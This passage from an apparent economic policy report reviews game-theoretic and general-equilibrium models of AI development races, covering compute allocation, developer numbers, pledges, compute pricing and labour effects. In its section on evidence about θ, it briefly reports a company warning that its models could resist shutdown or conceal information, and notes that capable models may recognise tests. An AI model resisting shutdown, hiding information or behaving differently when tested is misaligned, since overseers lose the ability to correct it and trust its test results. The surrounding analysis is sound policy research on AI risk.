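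A developer chooses the share x of its compute that goes to capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and customers get the rest. A higher x brings forward the arrival date T but leaves less time to learn how to make powerful models safe. This usually raises the cumulative hazard H, the danger added up over the whole race. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a cumulative hazard of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% probability.

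Each developer maximises

payoff = e^(−average H) × e^(−rT) × (B + pΠ)

The first factor is the chance that no developer causes a catastrophe, which depends on the average hazard across all developers. The second discounts later profits at a monthly rate r. In the brackets, B is what a surviving developer is worth without the prize, Π is the prize for commercial leadership, and p is the developer's chance of winning it.

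Arrival dates determine p, a developer's probability of winning. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much the market rewards being early. With Gan's κ of 0.075, a developer that arrives a year before two equally placed rivals wins 55% of the time, and the two rivals together win the other 45%.

Now suppose that one developer considers slowing down by a month. Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the hazard. The developer causes only 1/N of the industry's hazard, where N is the number of developers, so its delay gains it V/N. In exchange, it loses r by waiting and κ(N − 1)π/N through worse odds of winning, where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, Π/(Π + NB). It stops slowing down when the two sides are equal. Multiplying both by N gives

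V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Nr is the discount rate multiplied by the number of developers. One r is the ordinary loss from waiting, and the remaining (N − 1)r arises because a developer ignores most of the safety that its delay gives the others. The last term is a developer's incentive to take the prize from its N − 1 rivals, which grows when an early start is more decisive (κ) or the prize is a larger part of what is at stake (π). The prize only moves from one developer to another, as customers moved between firms in Mankiw and Whinston's account of excess entry.

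With three developers, the right-hand side is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3%. A developer will accept another month of delay only if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. If a common rule set the same research share for everyone, nobody could gain a lead, and the best share for the developers jointly would satisfy V = r = 0.25%.

| | Hazard cut needed to accept one more month | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the race | Probability of catastrophe |
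|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four developers | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The row for three developers is mostly assumed. Gan took the 18 months and the 75%, which are judgments rather than measurements, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that three racing developers spend half their compute on research, and chose κ to produce that result. He assumed a discount rate of 3% a year and a prize worth half of the industry's value. The rows for two and four developers show what follows if all of that is right.

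The 95% for four developers is the most that other research can take, because Gan's model assumes that safety research gets 5%. Developers in the model therefore never cut their safety budgets to go faster. They take the compute from customers, and safety suffers because there is less time for it. The model doesn't include the possibility that competition reduces the staff and chips set aside for safety.

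The results are sensitive to the assumptions. With three developers, halving κ lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, slightly more than removing a developer does. So customers' willingness to switch to a better model that comes later could matter as much as the number of competitors.

These results also depend on the level of danger. If a race at full speed carries a 25% risk, a common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If that risk is below about 12%, no value of κ can explain three developers spending only half their compute on research, because discounting and the neglected harm to rivals would already lead them to spend more. Surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5 to 10%, but those estimates do not assume a race at full speed.

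Gan's baseline also assumes that if all developers choose the same research share, the industry's total hazard is the same with two developers as with five. The entire rise from 53% to 81% therefore comes from developers choosing to go faster.

In a variant of the model, every developer carries the hazard it would have in a three-developer industry, so a fourth developer adds a source of danger. Each developer now weighs the same amount of its own hazard however many rivals it has. Gan's formula gives a required hazard cut of 7.5% with two developers, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. Research shares can therefore fall when a fourth or fifth developer enters, because each developer has a smaller chance of winning a prize that makes up less of the industry's value. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five, because something can go wrong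 in more places.

### The missing price

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues derive their result about fragmentation by assuming a fixed pool of resources, while Gan assumes that each developer has its own resources. Neither model therefore includes a price for compute or staff.

The earlier example can show how much the assumption matters. Suppose two developers have 30 units of resources each and a third arrives, so that the share each developer spends on speed rises from a third to 40%. In the few-buyers example, the third developer's arrival raised total use by an eighth, a case between the two extremes.

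| | Total resources | Spent on speed | Spent on safety | Safety spending per developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers | 60 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Third arrives, fixed pool | 60 | 24 | 36 | 12 |
| Third arrives, total rises by an eighth | 67.5 | 27 | 40.5 | 13.5 |
| Third arrives with its own resources | 90 | 36 | 54 | 18 |

When a new developer enters, spending on speed rises and safety spending per developer falls in every case. If the pool of resources is fixed, spending on speed rises by a fifth, total safety spending falls by a tenth, and safety spending per developer falls the most. If the newcomer brings its own resources, spending on speed rises by four fifths and total safety spending rises by more than a third.

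If developers can use each other's safety findings, total safety spending matters most, and a newcomer with its own resources might help. Spending per developer matters more if each has to test and repair its own models. A newcomer may add to the supply of compute but not of safety staff, if it buys chips that nobody would otherwise have made but hires its safety researchers from a rival.

The example keeps the split at 40% whatever happens to prices, but developers may change it when compute becomes more expensive. Neither of the two race models can represent this change.

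### Objections to counting developers

The effect of a new developer also depends on its priorities. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that entry by a cautious public developer can improve welfare in some environments. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, a government project that put safety before speed could offer a safer route to AGI and lead private firms to be more careful.

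The small example supports the first half of that claim more than the second. If the third developer spent only 10% of its budget on speed, its two rivals would become slightly less careful, raising their own share from 33% to 36%. But the newcomer would win about one race in eight with a much safer AI, and the overall probability of catastrophe would stay at about 33% instead of rising to 40%. The result may be different in the full version of the model, where firms care about catastrophes that others cause.

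Gan found that the number of developers stops mattering if every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. All of them then work from the same frontier, so none can win the prize by being faster. Each developer's research also moves everyone forward, so its contributions to the hazard and to earlier arrival shrink in the same proportion. The condition no longer contains N and becomes V = r, the same as under a common rule.

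In Gan's model, publishing dangerous knowledge removes the reason to hurry, although people usually worry that it speeds things up. Real publication comes with delays, however, and even a short delay gives the publisher a lead. The model leaves out that companies keep some research private and that foreign rivals can read whatever they publish. It is also hard to see who would publish first, because a developer that published alone would give its findings to rivals and get nothing back.

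*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines whether firms can restrain themselves without any rule. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, meaning that at least one firm would do better by changing its behaviour, and both can keep pace with safety instead. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last, even though both firms would prefer the slower one.

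This seems to contradict Tan's model, in which a worse catastrophe makes restraint less likely. The models differ in what a pause achieves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that pauses can bring the frontier closer to safety, and its rival can see the pause and respond. In Tan's model, the player who waits suffers the same catastrophe, caused by somebody else. Real developers are probably somewhere in between. A pause by the clear leader would gain some time, but a pause by the fifth-placed developer would gain very little. Fudenberg and Koh consider only two firms, so they don't show how a third would affect mutual restraint.

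They found that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can develop a model internally before anyone else finds out can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, there can be a maximum delay in discovery beyond which restraint breaks down. Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, knowing that a rival is close makes a team take more risk, but teams choose only once and can't respond to what they learn afterward. If firms can react, knowing that a rival has slowed down gives each a reason to slow down too.

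*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to release an AI system that improves with time. The first to release gets the larger share of the market, and both release too early. Qi also argues that additional firms make the rush worse, which puts safety in conflict with competition policy, but the paper's main model has only two firms. The preprint is labelled preliminary and has not been peer reviewed. It also assumes that a better system is always safer, which may be reasonable for a chatbot that makes things up. Gan's assumption that danger rises with capability fits the worry about catastrophe better.

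None of these models gives much weight to what customers gain. Developers in Gan's model take compute away from customers without losing any revenue, which understates the drawbacks of a long delay. The common rule maximises the developers' joint payoff and leaves out consumers and everyone else a catastrophe would hurt, so it understates the benefits of delay. The models therefore don't establish how many developers there should be, even if more developers mean more risk.

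### Mergers, pledges and common rules

Armstrong and colleagues thought encouraging groups to merge was the most helpful way to change the number of teams. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also list consolidation as one of the policies that can improve welfare in some environments. In Gan's model, going from three developers to two lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53%.

That last figure is a poor guide to a merger. When Gan removes a developer, its compute disappears too, whereas two companies that merge keep their chips and most of their staff. The fixed-pool model fits better, since the industry's resources stay the same and each remaining firm has more. Below the critical number, having fewer firms and giving each more resources both lower the risk. Above it, the extra resources per firm partly offset the benefit of having fewer firms, but a less fragmented industry is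 still safer in that model. The own-resources assumption suits cases such as a new company that raises money from investors who would otherwise have stayed out of AI and builds data centres nobody else had planned.

None of the race models counts the extra buyer power that a merger creates as a cost.

Models differ on how rivals respond when one developer promises to slow down. According to the Harris School of Public Policy account, if a company can convincingly commit to more safety, its competitors should slow down as well. In Gan's model, the response depends on the number of developers, N. When one developer slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times a developer's value without the prize. With two developers, that threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three it is 3, which is the ratio Gan assumed, so the rivals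 don't respond to a small change. The threshold rises to 8 with four developers and 15 with five, and if the ratio is below the threshold, the rivals speed up.

A rival whose odds of winning have improved has more to lose in a catastrophe, which gives it a reason to be careful. But when there are many developers, better odds also make each additional month of lead more valuable. A new developer could therefore weaken unilateral pledges even if it doesn't affect input prices.

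Large pledges reduce risk more than small ones, though not by much. If one of Gan's three developers cuts its research from 50% of its compute to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If the same limit applied to all three, the probability would fall to 6%. The developer making the pledge therefore gives up nearly all of its research for about a quarter of the reduction in risk that a common limit would bring.

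Qi finds that voluntary commitments can last if they are public and others can detect a breach. Fudenberg and Koh's result on secrecy is consistent with this. A pledge about releases may be easier to police than one about research, because outsiders can see when a company releases a model but can't easily see how much of its compute goes to research.

Common rules work best in most of these models, but the type of rule matters. Qi compares a minimum standard of quality with a compulsory waiting period before release. The right standard achieves the best outcome, but the waiting period does harm because firms announce their models earlier to get to the front of the queue. The harm depends on Qi's assumption that development stops at the announcement. If a developer could keep fixing its model during the wait, the delay might do some good.

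The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026, is a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. It doesn't cover speed, and Gan argues that it won't slow the race. To see how much it might help by raising safety effort, he increased every developer's safety share in his model from 5% to 25% of compute. The probability of catastrophe fell from 75% to 54%, even though developers reacted by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. Removing the third developer has about the same effect, so the audits could be worth having if they led to five times as much safety research. Adding a common rule on speed would lower the probability to 4%.

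Few governments would wait 69 months, the length of the race under Gan's common rule, for technology they wanted. If the rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, it would at best lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. The rule would also be hard to keep, because the full version requires a developer to wait for months that lower the hazard by only 0.25%, while the developer would privately prefer to skip any month that lowers it by less than 8.3%. Competition authorities may also scrutinize an agreement among competitors to hold back research, even if it does not affect their prices.

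A common rule would in principle make the number of developers irrelevant, since N does not appear in V = r. But this holds only for the developers the rule covers. A newcomer outside the rule would enter the race in about the best possible position, because its competitors would have agreed not to respond.

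## Theory: how the price of compute changes spending on safety

The race models in the previous section leave out the price of compute. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) centres on it. In the paper's model, developers buy compute and divide it between improving a system's performance and making it safer. Cheaper compute lets a developer do more of both, so it could make a disaster either more or less likely.

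### Two uses for the same chips

Each developer buys compute at a price r per unit. It puts Xp units into performance and Xs units into safety, which produce

p = B·Xp^β

s = A·Xs^α·p^(−θ)

Here p is performance and s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so s = 3 means odds of three to one, or a 75% chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive each kind of work is. Using 1% more compute for performance raises performance by about β percent, and using 1% more for safety raises the odds by about α percent. Both relationships are power laws. Experiments support this form fairly well for performance, but Jensen and colleagues say there is much less research on how safety scales.

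The last parameter, θ, is the percentage by which the odds fall when performance rises by 1%. A high θ means a large safety tax, the extra cost of deploying a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one. θ can also be negative, as it might be for self-driving cars, because few people would buy a fast one that often crashed.

A developer's chance of winning the race, q, is its share of total performance. The winner gets a prize worth 1 unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody gets the prize and each developer loses d. Everybody pays for their compute either way. If σ is the chance that no disaster happens, a developer therefore maximises

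payoff = σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xs + Xp)

Jensen and colleagues calculate the risk in two ways. In the first, any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins, so σ is the product of all the developers' chances of avoiding one. If two developers each have three-to-one odds of avoiding a disaster, σ is 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%. In the second, only the winner can cause a disaster, so σ is 75% for the same two developers, and the first term of the payoff uses the winner's own safety. The first version suits accidents during development, and the second suits dangers that appear only when someone deploys the finished system.

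### When expensive compute makes AI safer

Suppose a developer multiplies both uses of compute by c. The extra safety compute multiplies the odds by c^α. Performance rises by a factor of c^β, which multiplies the odds by c^(−θβ). Together, they multiply the odds by

c^(α − θβ)

If α and β are both 0.5, doubling both uses multiplies the odds of a safe outcome by 1.19 when θ is 0.5 and by 0.84 when θ is 1.5. When θ is 1, the odds stay the same.

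A price rise does the reverse. At any given level of safety, the amount of money a developer finds worth spending on each use doesn't depend on r, so a doubled price at first halves both quantities. For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues found that more expensive compute raises safety if and only if

θ > α/β

The condition is easier to interpret when written as θβ > α. Cutting performance compute by 1% raises the odds by θβ percent, and cutting safety compute by 1% lowers them by α percent. Expensive compute helps if the first effect is larger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that extra resources can raise or lower risk, but in their model the direction depends on the number of firms.

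The scaling formula would apply exactly to a developer that always kept a fixed share of its compute for safety. OpenAI made a limited promise of this kind in 2023, pledging 20% of the compute it had secured by then to superintelligence alignment over four years (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). Developers without such a rule can change the split as the risk changes, which usually reduces the effect of a price change.

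Making safety work more productive has a different effect from making compute cheaper. In Jensen's *Safety and performance with competing managers*, raising the productivity of safety work (A) increases both safety and performance, because developers use some of the savings to compete. Raising the productivity of performance work (B) increases performance but does not improve safety. Spending savings on safety also benefits a developer's rivals, whereas spending them on performance raises its own chance of winning at their expense. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes an extreme case in which a breakthrough makes alignment cheap and companies still deploy systems as risky as before.

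### Different prices for different developers

The analysis so far assumes that every developer pays the same price for compute. In practice, a cloud company can favour one customer, and Jensen and colleagues give Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as an example. Amazon and Google have likewise invested billions of dollars in Anthropic while providing its cloud infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026). A stake in a customer gives a supplier a reason to offer good terms, though it doesn't prove that the supplier did so.

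If developers lose from disasters (d > 0), a large enough subsidy to one developer brings the chance of a safe outcome arbitrarily close to 100%. Its rivals can hardly compete, so it can put less into performance and spend its cheap compute on safety. Unless θ is low, safety falls at first as the subsidy grows and rises only later, because with a smaller subsidy the race is still close and the favoured developer uses some of the cheap compute to pull ahead.

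This result depends on the assumption that the prize has a fixed size. A company with paying customers surely gains from a better system even if it has no rivals, so it still has a reason to keep pushing performance. The model also leaves out any harm from leaving customers with one supplier.

**A subsidy to the more productive developer.** Jensen and colleagues also made one developer twice as productive at performance work and halved the price of compute for one developer or the other. When θ is high, subsidizing the leader is safer than subsidizing the laggard, because a larger lead puts the leader under less pressure, while a smaller one makes both developers cut corners on safety. When θ is very high, giving no subsidy is safer still.

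When θ is low and either developer can cause a disaster, helping the laggard is better than helping the leader. Both developers are then willing to invest in safety, and the main danger is that a laggard too far behind will cut corners to keep up. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the leader is better whenever θ is above −1, presumably because the laggard's carelessness matters less when the laggard is unlikely to win.

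**A subsidy to the more safety-conscious developer.** Here one developer correctly believes that A is 10, while its rival believes that A is higher and so thinks safety is cheaper than it is. Subsidizing the cautious developer can reduce overall safety when the difference in beliefs is modest, because the rival takes more risk to catch up and the cautious developer may not be able to offset this. If the rival gets the subsidy instead, it faces less pressure, and the cautious developer won't cut its own safety very much to compete.

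If the rival thinks safety takes almost no effort, however, it will neglect safety even when it is ahead. Helping the cautious developer is then better because it makes the reckless rival less likely to win. This holds only if the winner alone can cause a disaster, because otherwise the rival remains dangerous after it loses.

A developer may also be cautious because it would lose more in a disaster. In one example, one developer's d is twice the other's, and either can cause a disaster. At every value of θ shown, subsidising the *less* worried developer gives the safer result. The answer changes with other parameter values, so a government would find it hard to use this finding even if it knew what each developer believed.

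Jensen's summary of the work, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing prices alone doesn't look especially promising. It suggests that a discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better. Such a discount rewards safety directly, whereas an unconditional one lets the developer use all the extra compute for racing.

### How firm these results are

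Jensen and colleagues checked their claims at a finite set of test points instead of proving them for all parameter values. At each point, they used a computer to find an equilibrium by letting each developer respond to the others' last choices until no developer changed its own. They accepted a claim if it held at every point, and they describe the claims as robust observations instead of strict mathematical results.

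The condition on θ is firmer than the findings about subsidies because simple algebra explains it. Most of the analysis covers two developers, and the model has no entry or exit. Jensen and colleagues suggest adding entry as an extension.

### A higher price and one more rival

In this model, a newcomer increases both the number of rivals and r. The calculation below combines these two effects. It is an inference from Jensen and colleagues' equations and the few-buyers example, in which a third developer raised the price of compute by 9%, and does not come from a published study.

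The developers are identical, with α = β = 0.5, A = 10, B = 1 and a starting price of 1. If a disaster happens, they lose only the prize (d = 0). The table gives the probability of disaster.

| | Any developer can cause a disaster, θ = 0.5 | Any developer can, θ = 1.5 | Only the winner can, θ = 0.5 | Only the winner can, θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers | 38.3% | 17.8% | 20.7% | 9.4% |
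| Two developers, compute price doubled | 41.8% | 16.3% | 22.8% | 8.6% |
| Three developers, original price | 57.8% | 27.4% | 23.1% | 10.4% |
| Three developers, price 9% higher | 58.4% | 27.1% | 23.4% | 10.3% |

Only the changes down each column are meaningful. The choice of units makes a higher θ look safer, because performance is below 1 in these units and a higher θ therefore raises the starting odds.

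The third developer raises the risk in every column, and the 9% price rise has little effect. When θ is 0.5, the higher price slightly increases the risk, because developers cut safety work and the slower progress doesn't make up for it. When θ is 1.5, the higher price offsets a small part of the risk added by the third developer. To offset all of it, the price would have to roughly double if only the winner can cause a disaster, or rise about thirtyfold if any developer can.

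Much of the increase in the first two columns comes from adding a third company that could have an accident, not from racing. When θ is 0.5, the probability would rise from 38.3% to 51.5% even if all three developers were as careful as the original two. Less careful behaviour adds the remaining 6 points or so.

In this example, if θ is below α/β, the higher price and the extra rivalry both increase risk, so entry adds risk whatever their sizes. If θ is above α/β, they have opposite effects, and whether entry adds risk depends on which is larger. If supply is fully elastic, entry does not raise the price, so only the extra rivalry affects risk.

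The extra rival can sometimes make each developer more careful. Suppose that any developer can cause a disaster, that each developer also loses as much in a disaster as the prize is worth (d = 1), and that θ is 1.5. Adding a third developer reduces each one's chance of the prize but not what it would lose by causing a disaster, and each becomes very slightly more careful. Total risk still rises, from about 11% to 16%, much as it did in Gan's variant with a separate hazard for each developer.

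### What compute costs a developer that already has it

Developers in the model can buy as much compute as they like at the price r, but Anthropic can't, at least in the short run. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic states in its prospectus that it buys capacity long in advance and has consistently had more customer demand than available compute. A higher market price today doesn't change the number of chips it has today.

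The opportunity cost of using a chip for safety is what the chip would have earned or achieved in another use. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. That is an average over all its compute, so it doesn't show what one more chip would earn, but it suggests that setting chips aside for safety now costs much more in lost sales. A newcomer that took some of Anthropic's customers might therefore lower the opportunity cost of safety compute at Anthropic, even while raising the market price of chips.

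A developer can also take compute for safety from a third source, the compute that serves its customers. Gan compared this with taking it from capability research, for a single regulated developer. In his baseline, taking compute from customers, mostly early on, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability. When research uses more than about 64% of compute, customers lose less service if the developer slows research instead. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, but that figure includes free users and internal use.

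A tax on AI chips would raise r for everyone. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether such a tax should fund safety research. If θ is below α/β, the tax would weaken developers' own safety work, and the research it funded would have to make up for that loss before there was any net gain in safety.

### What the evidence says about θ

There is no good estimate of θ, and Jensen writes that the model cannot be used to determine which values are accurate. It is also hard to estimate θ from the evidence, because s is the odds of avoiding a disaster that hasn't happened.

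Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Bai and colleagues, in which language models trained to be helpful and ones trained to be harmless improved similarly as they grew. That would fit a low θ. But the study varied model size rather than the compute spent on safety, and a chatbot that refuses bad requests may still be dangerous in other ways.

More recent evidence suggests that θ is positive. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models could try to resist shutdown or conceal information, The Straits Times reported. The company also says there that it has delayed releases so that safety measures could keep pace with capabilities, according to Gan. A company wouldn't need to delay releases if safety improved automatically with performance. But expensive compute helps only if θ exceeds α/β, and a few delayed releases can't show that it does.

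Gan's models use three assumptions, none of them estimates, that make expensive compute look better for safety. The first is that danger rises with capability. The second is that the pace of safety learning depends on safety's share of compute, not on the total, so if compute became scarcer and the shares stayed the same, capability research would slow down but safety research would not. The third is that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute.

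A laboratory could learn something about θβ by training models with different amounts of performance compute and the same safety compute, then comparing how often they fail the same tests. Varying the safety compute instead would give α. The failure rate would be a proxy for the probability of disaster, and an unreliable one if capable models can recognise a test, but using it would be better than guessing.

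### If safety needs people more than chips

If safety work uses staff but no compute, a higher compute price slows performance without directly reducing safety work. It therefore raises safety whenever θ is positive, not only when θ exceeds α/β. By the same reasoning, a general compute subsidy lowers safety unless performance and safety rise together.

A newcomer also hires safety staff, however, and that raises their pay. If each developer spends the same amount on them as before, it employs fewer. Roughly, safety falls if

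% rise in safety pay > (θβ/α) × % rise in compute price

This condition, too, is an inference from the model. With α and β equal and compute 9% more expensive, safety falls if the pay of safety staff rises by more than about 4.5% when θ is 0.5, or 14% when θ is 1.5. A newcomer could easily raise pay that much by hiring aggressively from a small pool of experienced people. Jensen and colleagues chose to model compute partly because companies can expand physical capital more easily than labour after a price change, which suggests pay may rise more than chip prices.

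Capability research also needs people. If the newcomer mainly bids up engineers' pay, it slows its rivals' capability research and may improve safety in the same way as expensive chips. But some researchers can do either capability or safety work, so a laboratory that loses engineers may replace them with safety staff.

How much safety work depends on chips is uncertain. Gan reports that Anthropic, using best-effort labels, estimated that safety took about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026. The low figure might mean that safety work relies mostly on people, or just that it gets few chips. In either case, the figure may not stay low, because safety work will probably need more compute as AI models do more of the research themselves. The threshold for θ would then move back up towards α/β.

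## Theory: general-equilibrium models of AI producers

The few-buyers model starts with a supply price and leaves out where the next unit of an input comes from. General-equilibrium models can also include the employers that engineers leave to join AI developers, and the people whose work AI takes over.

### Engineers and the workers AI can replace

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which people build AI and other industries use it. It groups workers by how AI affects their jobs instead of by skill. Complementary workers, such as machine-learning engineers and system architects, can build AI or work in other industries, and AI can't replace them in either job. Substitutable workers do tasks that AI can also do, such as customer service or routine coding, and some can also help build AI. Each group has a fixed number of workers, who move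 freely between employers. A third group, which includes doctors and teachers, neither builds AI nor competes with it. Its pay rises in line with the economy's output, and Jackson and Kanik leave it out when they study a single AI producer.

As long as other industries use both AI and substitutable workers for the same tasks, the wage of those workers must equal the price of AI that does the same amount of work. When AI becomes cheaper to make, that wage falls. Engineers (short for all complementary workers) gain because AI producers want them to build AI and other industries want them to work alongside it.

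### Why a single producer makes less AI

Now suppose that one company makes all the AI. When it decides how many workers of each kind to hire, it takes into account that hiring more engineers raises their pay and that selling more AI lowers the price of AI.

The company hires substitutable workers until one more adds exactly one unit of AI. That worker would otherwise have done one unit of the same work in another industry, so hiring them changes neither the total amount of that work nor anyone's pay. The company's power over pay therefore gives it no reason to choose a different mix of workers than competing producers would.

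Competing AI producers hire engineers until the next one would bring in only as much as he or she costs. A single producer stops earlier and operates on a smaller scale, because hiring another engineer would also raise the pay of all its other engineers and lower the price of all the AI it sells. With less AI in use, workers whom AI can replace face less competition and earn more. Engineers earn less because more of them stay in other industries, where each has less AI to work with. Total output is lower because competition would have put engineers where they produce the most.

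A numerical example shows how large these effects can be. It uses the parameters of Jackson and Kanik's graphs, in which only engineers build AI, and assumes that one engineer can build enough AI to do the work of four substitutable workers. The economy has one unit of each kind of worker. If a share L of the engineers builds AI, other industries have M = 1 + 4L units of substitutable work, from people and AI together, and E = 1 − L engineers. They produce

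Y = √(M × E)

and pay each substitutable worker s and each engineer e, where

s = ½√(E/M) and e = ½√(M/E)

One more engineer building AI brings in 4s and costs e. Competing producers hire until 4s = e, which happens when L is 3/8. A single producer chooses L to maximize its profit, L(4s − e).

| AI producers | Engineers who build AI | Engineers' pay | Substitutable workers' pay (also the price of AI) | Total output | Producers' combined profit |
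|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0 |
| One | 17.8% | 0.72 | 0.35 | 1.186 | 0.12 |
| Two | 24.6% | 0.81 | 0.31 | 1.223 | 0.10 |
| Three | 28.0% | 0.86 | 0.29 | 1.235 | 0.09 |
| Perfect competition | 37.5% | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.250 | 0 |

With one AI producer, output is 5% lower than under perfect competition, engineers earn 28% less and substitutable workers earn 39% more. Jackson and Kanik prove that the directions of these differences hold at any level of AI productivity between the point where industries start to use AI and the point where, under competition, AI has replaced all substitutable workers outside the AI industry.

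The single producer has market power both as a buyer of engineers' time and as a seller of AI. In this example, it hires 18% of engineers. It would hire 23% if it ignored its effect on their pay, and 26% if it ignored its effect on the price of AI. The two kinds of power matter about equally here, but the balance would be different with other parameters.

### From two producers to three

Jackson and Kanik compare one producer with perfect competition, but they do not compare two producers with three. The rows for two and three producers are inferred from their equations and do not come from a published study. This inference relies on the assumption that each producer decides how many engineers to hire while taking its rivals' hiring as given, as in the few-buyers model.

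When the third producer enters, engineers' pay rises by about 6%, substitutable workers' pay falls by about 5% and total output rises by 1%. The newcomer hires 9.3% of the economy's engineers. Its two rivals' combined share of engineers falls by 6.0 percentage points, and other industries' share falls by 3.3. The rivals would therefore otherwise have employed almost two thirds of the newcomer's engineers, close to the share in the few-buyers example.

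In this model, the number of engineers in the economy is fixed, but the AI industry can hire people who do similar work elsewhere. Assuming that the industry has a fixed pool is therefore too pessimistic for engineers, unless most of them already work for AI developers. The assumption may be closer to the truth for people who specialise in testing frontier models for dangerous behaviour, because few employers outside the industry have such specialists.

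The third producer earns 0.029 before setup costs but adds only 0.012 to output, so, as in the few-buyers example, it may enter even when its setup costs exceed what it adds. Every other employer of engineers, including banks and hospitals that never buy from the third producer, also has to pay the higher wage.

Training more engineers may not hold down their pay. Jackson and Kanik find that, under perfect competition, the ratio of engineers' pay to substitutable workers' pay depends only on how AI is made and how productive that process is. If the number of engineers in the example doubles, their pay stays at 1.00 because the AI industry grows until it has absorbed enough of them. The number who build AI rises from 0.375 to 0.875. This result requires that AI and substitutable workers be perfect substitutes, and that the industry can sell the extra AI without replacing all of those workers.

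### Who gains from more competition

Everyone in the model consumes the same product, so higher output leaves more to share, but some people may still not get more. In the example, substitutable workers earn 0.50 without AI, 0.35 with one AI producer and 0.25 under perfect competition. More competition therefore makes them worse off unless somebody compensates them.

Under perfect competition, a government could tax engineers enough to raise substitutable workers' income to 0.35 and still leave engineers with 0.90, more than the 0.72 they earn when there is one producer. Jackson and Kanik likewise find that competition with redistribution leaves all workers better off than monopoly does. Taxing only the single producer's profit would not be enough to compensate substitutable workers at this stage, because the whole profit is 0.12 and they have lost 0.15 compared with having no AI. In Jackson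 and Kanik's simulation, profit covers the loss only once an engineer can build enough AI to replace about 5.9 workers.

The model takes AI productivity as given, so it can't show whether a single producer's profits would pay for faster progress. Jackson and Kanik leave that to future research. Chips and power do not appear in the equations, but they argue by the same logic that if AI production needs scarce equipment, energy or land, part of the gain from AI goes to whoever owns these.

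### When a country buys its AI from abroad

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, study the sale of AI rather than its production. In their model, a country imports AI from a foreign supplier that sets the price and takes the profit abroad. This describes most countries fairly well. They argue that it can also usefully approximate a country whose own AI companies share their profits with few people.

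In the main version of the model, one sector never uses AI. The other consists of many firms that sell slightly different products and can replace all their unskilled workers with AI. The AI supplier charges these firms a fixed access fee and a usage fee for each unit they produce. The usage fee makes every product more expensive, while the access fee makes it less worthwhile to run a firm, so customers have fewer products to choose from.

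Firms can always return to the old method, which limits what the supplier can charge. They stay with AI as long as

usage fee ≤ old unit cost × [F/(F + access fee)]^(1/(σ − 1)) − skilled labour cost per unit

Here F is the licence fee or rent that a firm pays at home with or without AI, and σ measures how readily customers switch between products. Suppose, with invented numbers, that F is 16, σ is 3, a unit costs 10 by the old method, and a unit made with AI needs skilled labour costing 2. The supplier can then charge a usage fee of up to 8 per unit if there is no access fee, or up to 6 if the access fee is 9. If a regulator capped the usage fee at 4, the supplier could raise the access fee to about 28. Athey and Scott Morton therefore conclude that regulators need to watch both fees.

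With the same numbers, the supplier can end up with the whole benefit. At an access fee of 9 and a usage fee of 6, AI cuts unit costs from 10 to 8. If the sector accounts for half of spending, the lower costs alone raise welfare by 12%. But at a given level of income, the access fee reduces the number of firms by 36%. The loss of variety exactly cancels the gain, because these fees leave firms no better off with AI than without it. Welfare then changes only through national income, which fees paid abroad tend to reduce. A 3% fall in income would leave the country nearly 4% worse off than without AI.

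When firms in one sector adopt AI, unskilled workers move into the other sector, where their pay falls because each additional worker adds less output than the one before. If AI is cheap, lower prices offset part of this loss. Suppose their pay falls from 100 to 80 and prices fall by 10%, so they can buy 11% less than before. The AI supplier then raises its fees. Prices rise to 2% below their original level and pay recovers only to 82, so these workers can buy 16% less than before AI. Athey and Scott Morton call this "double harm".

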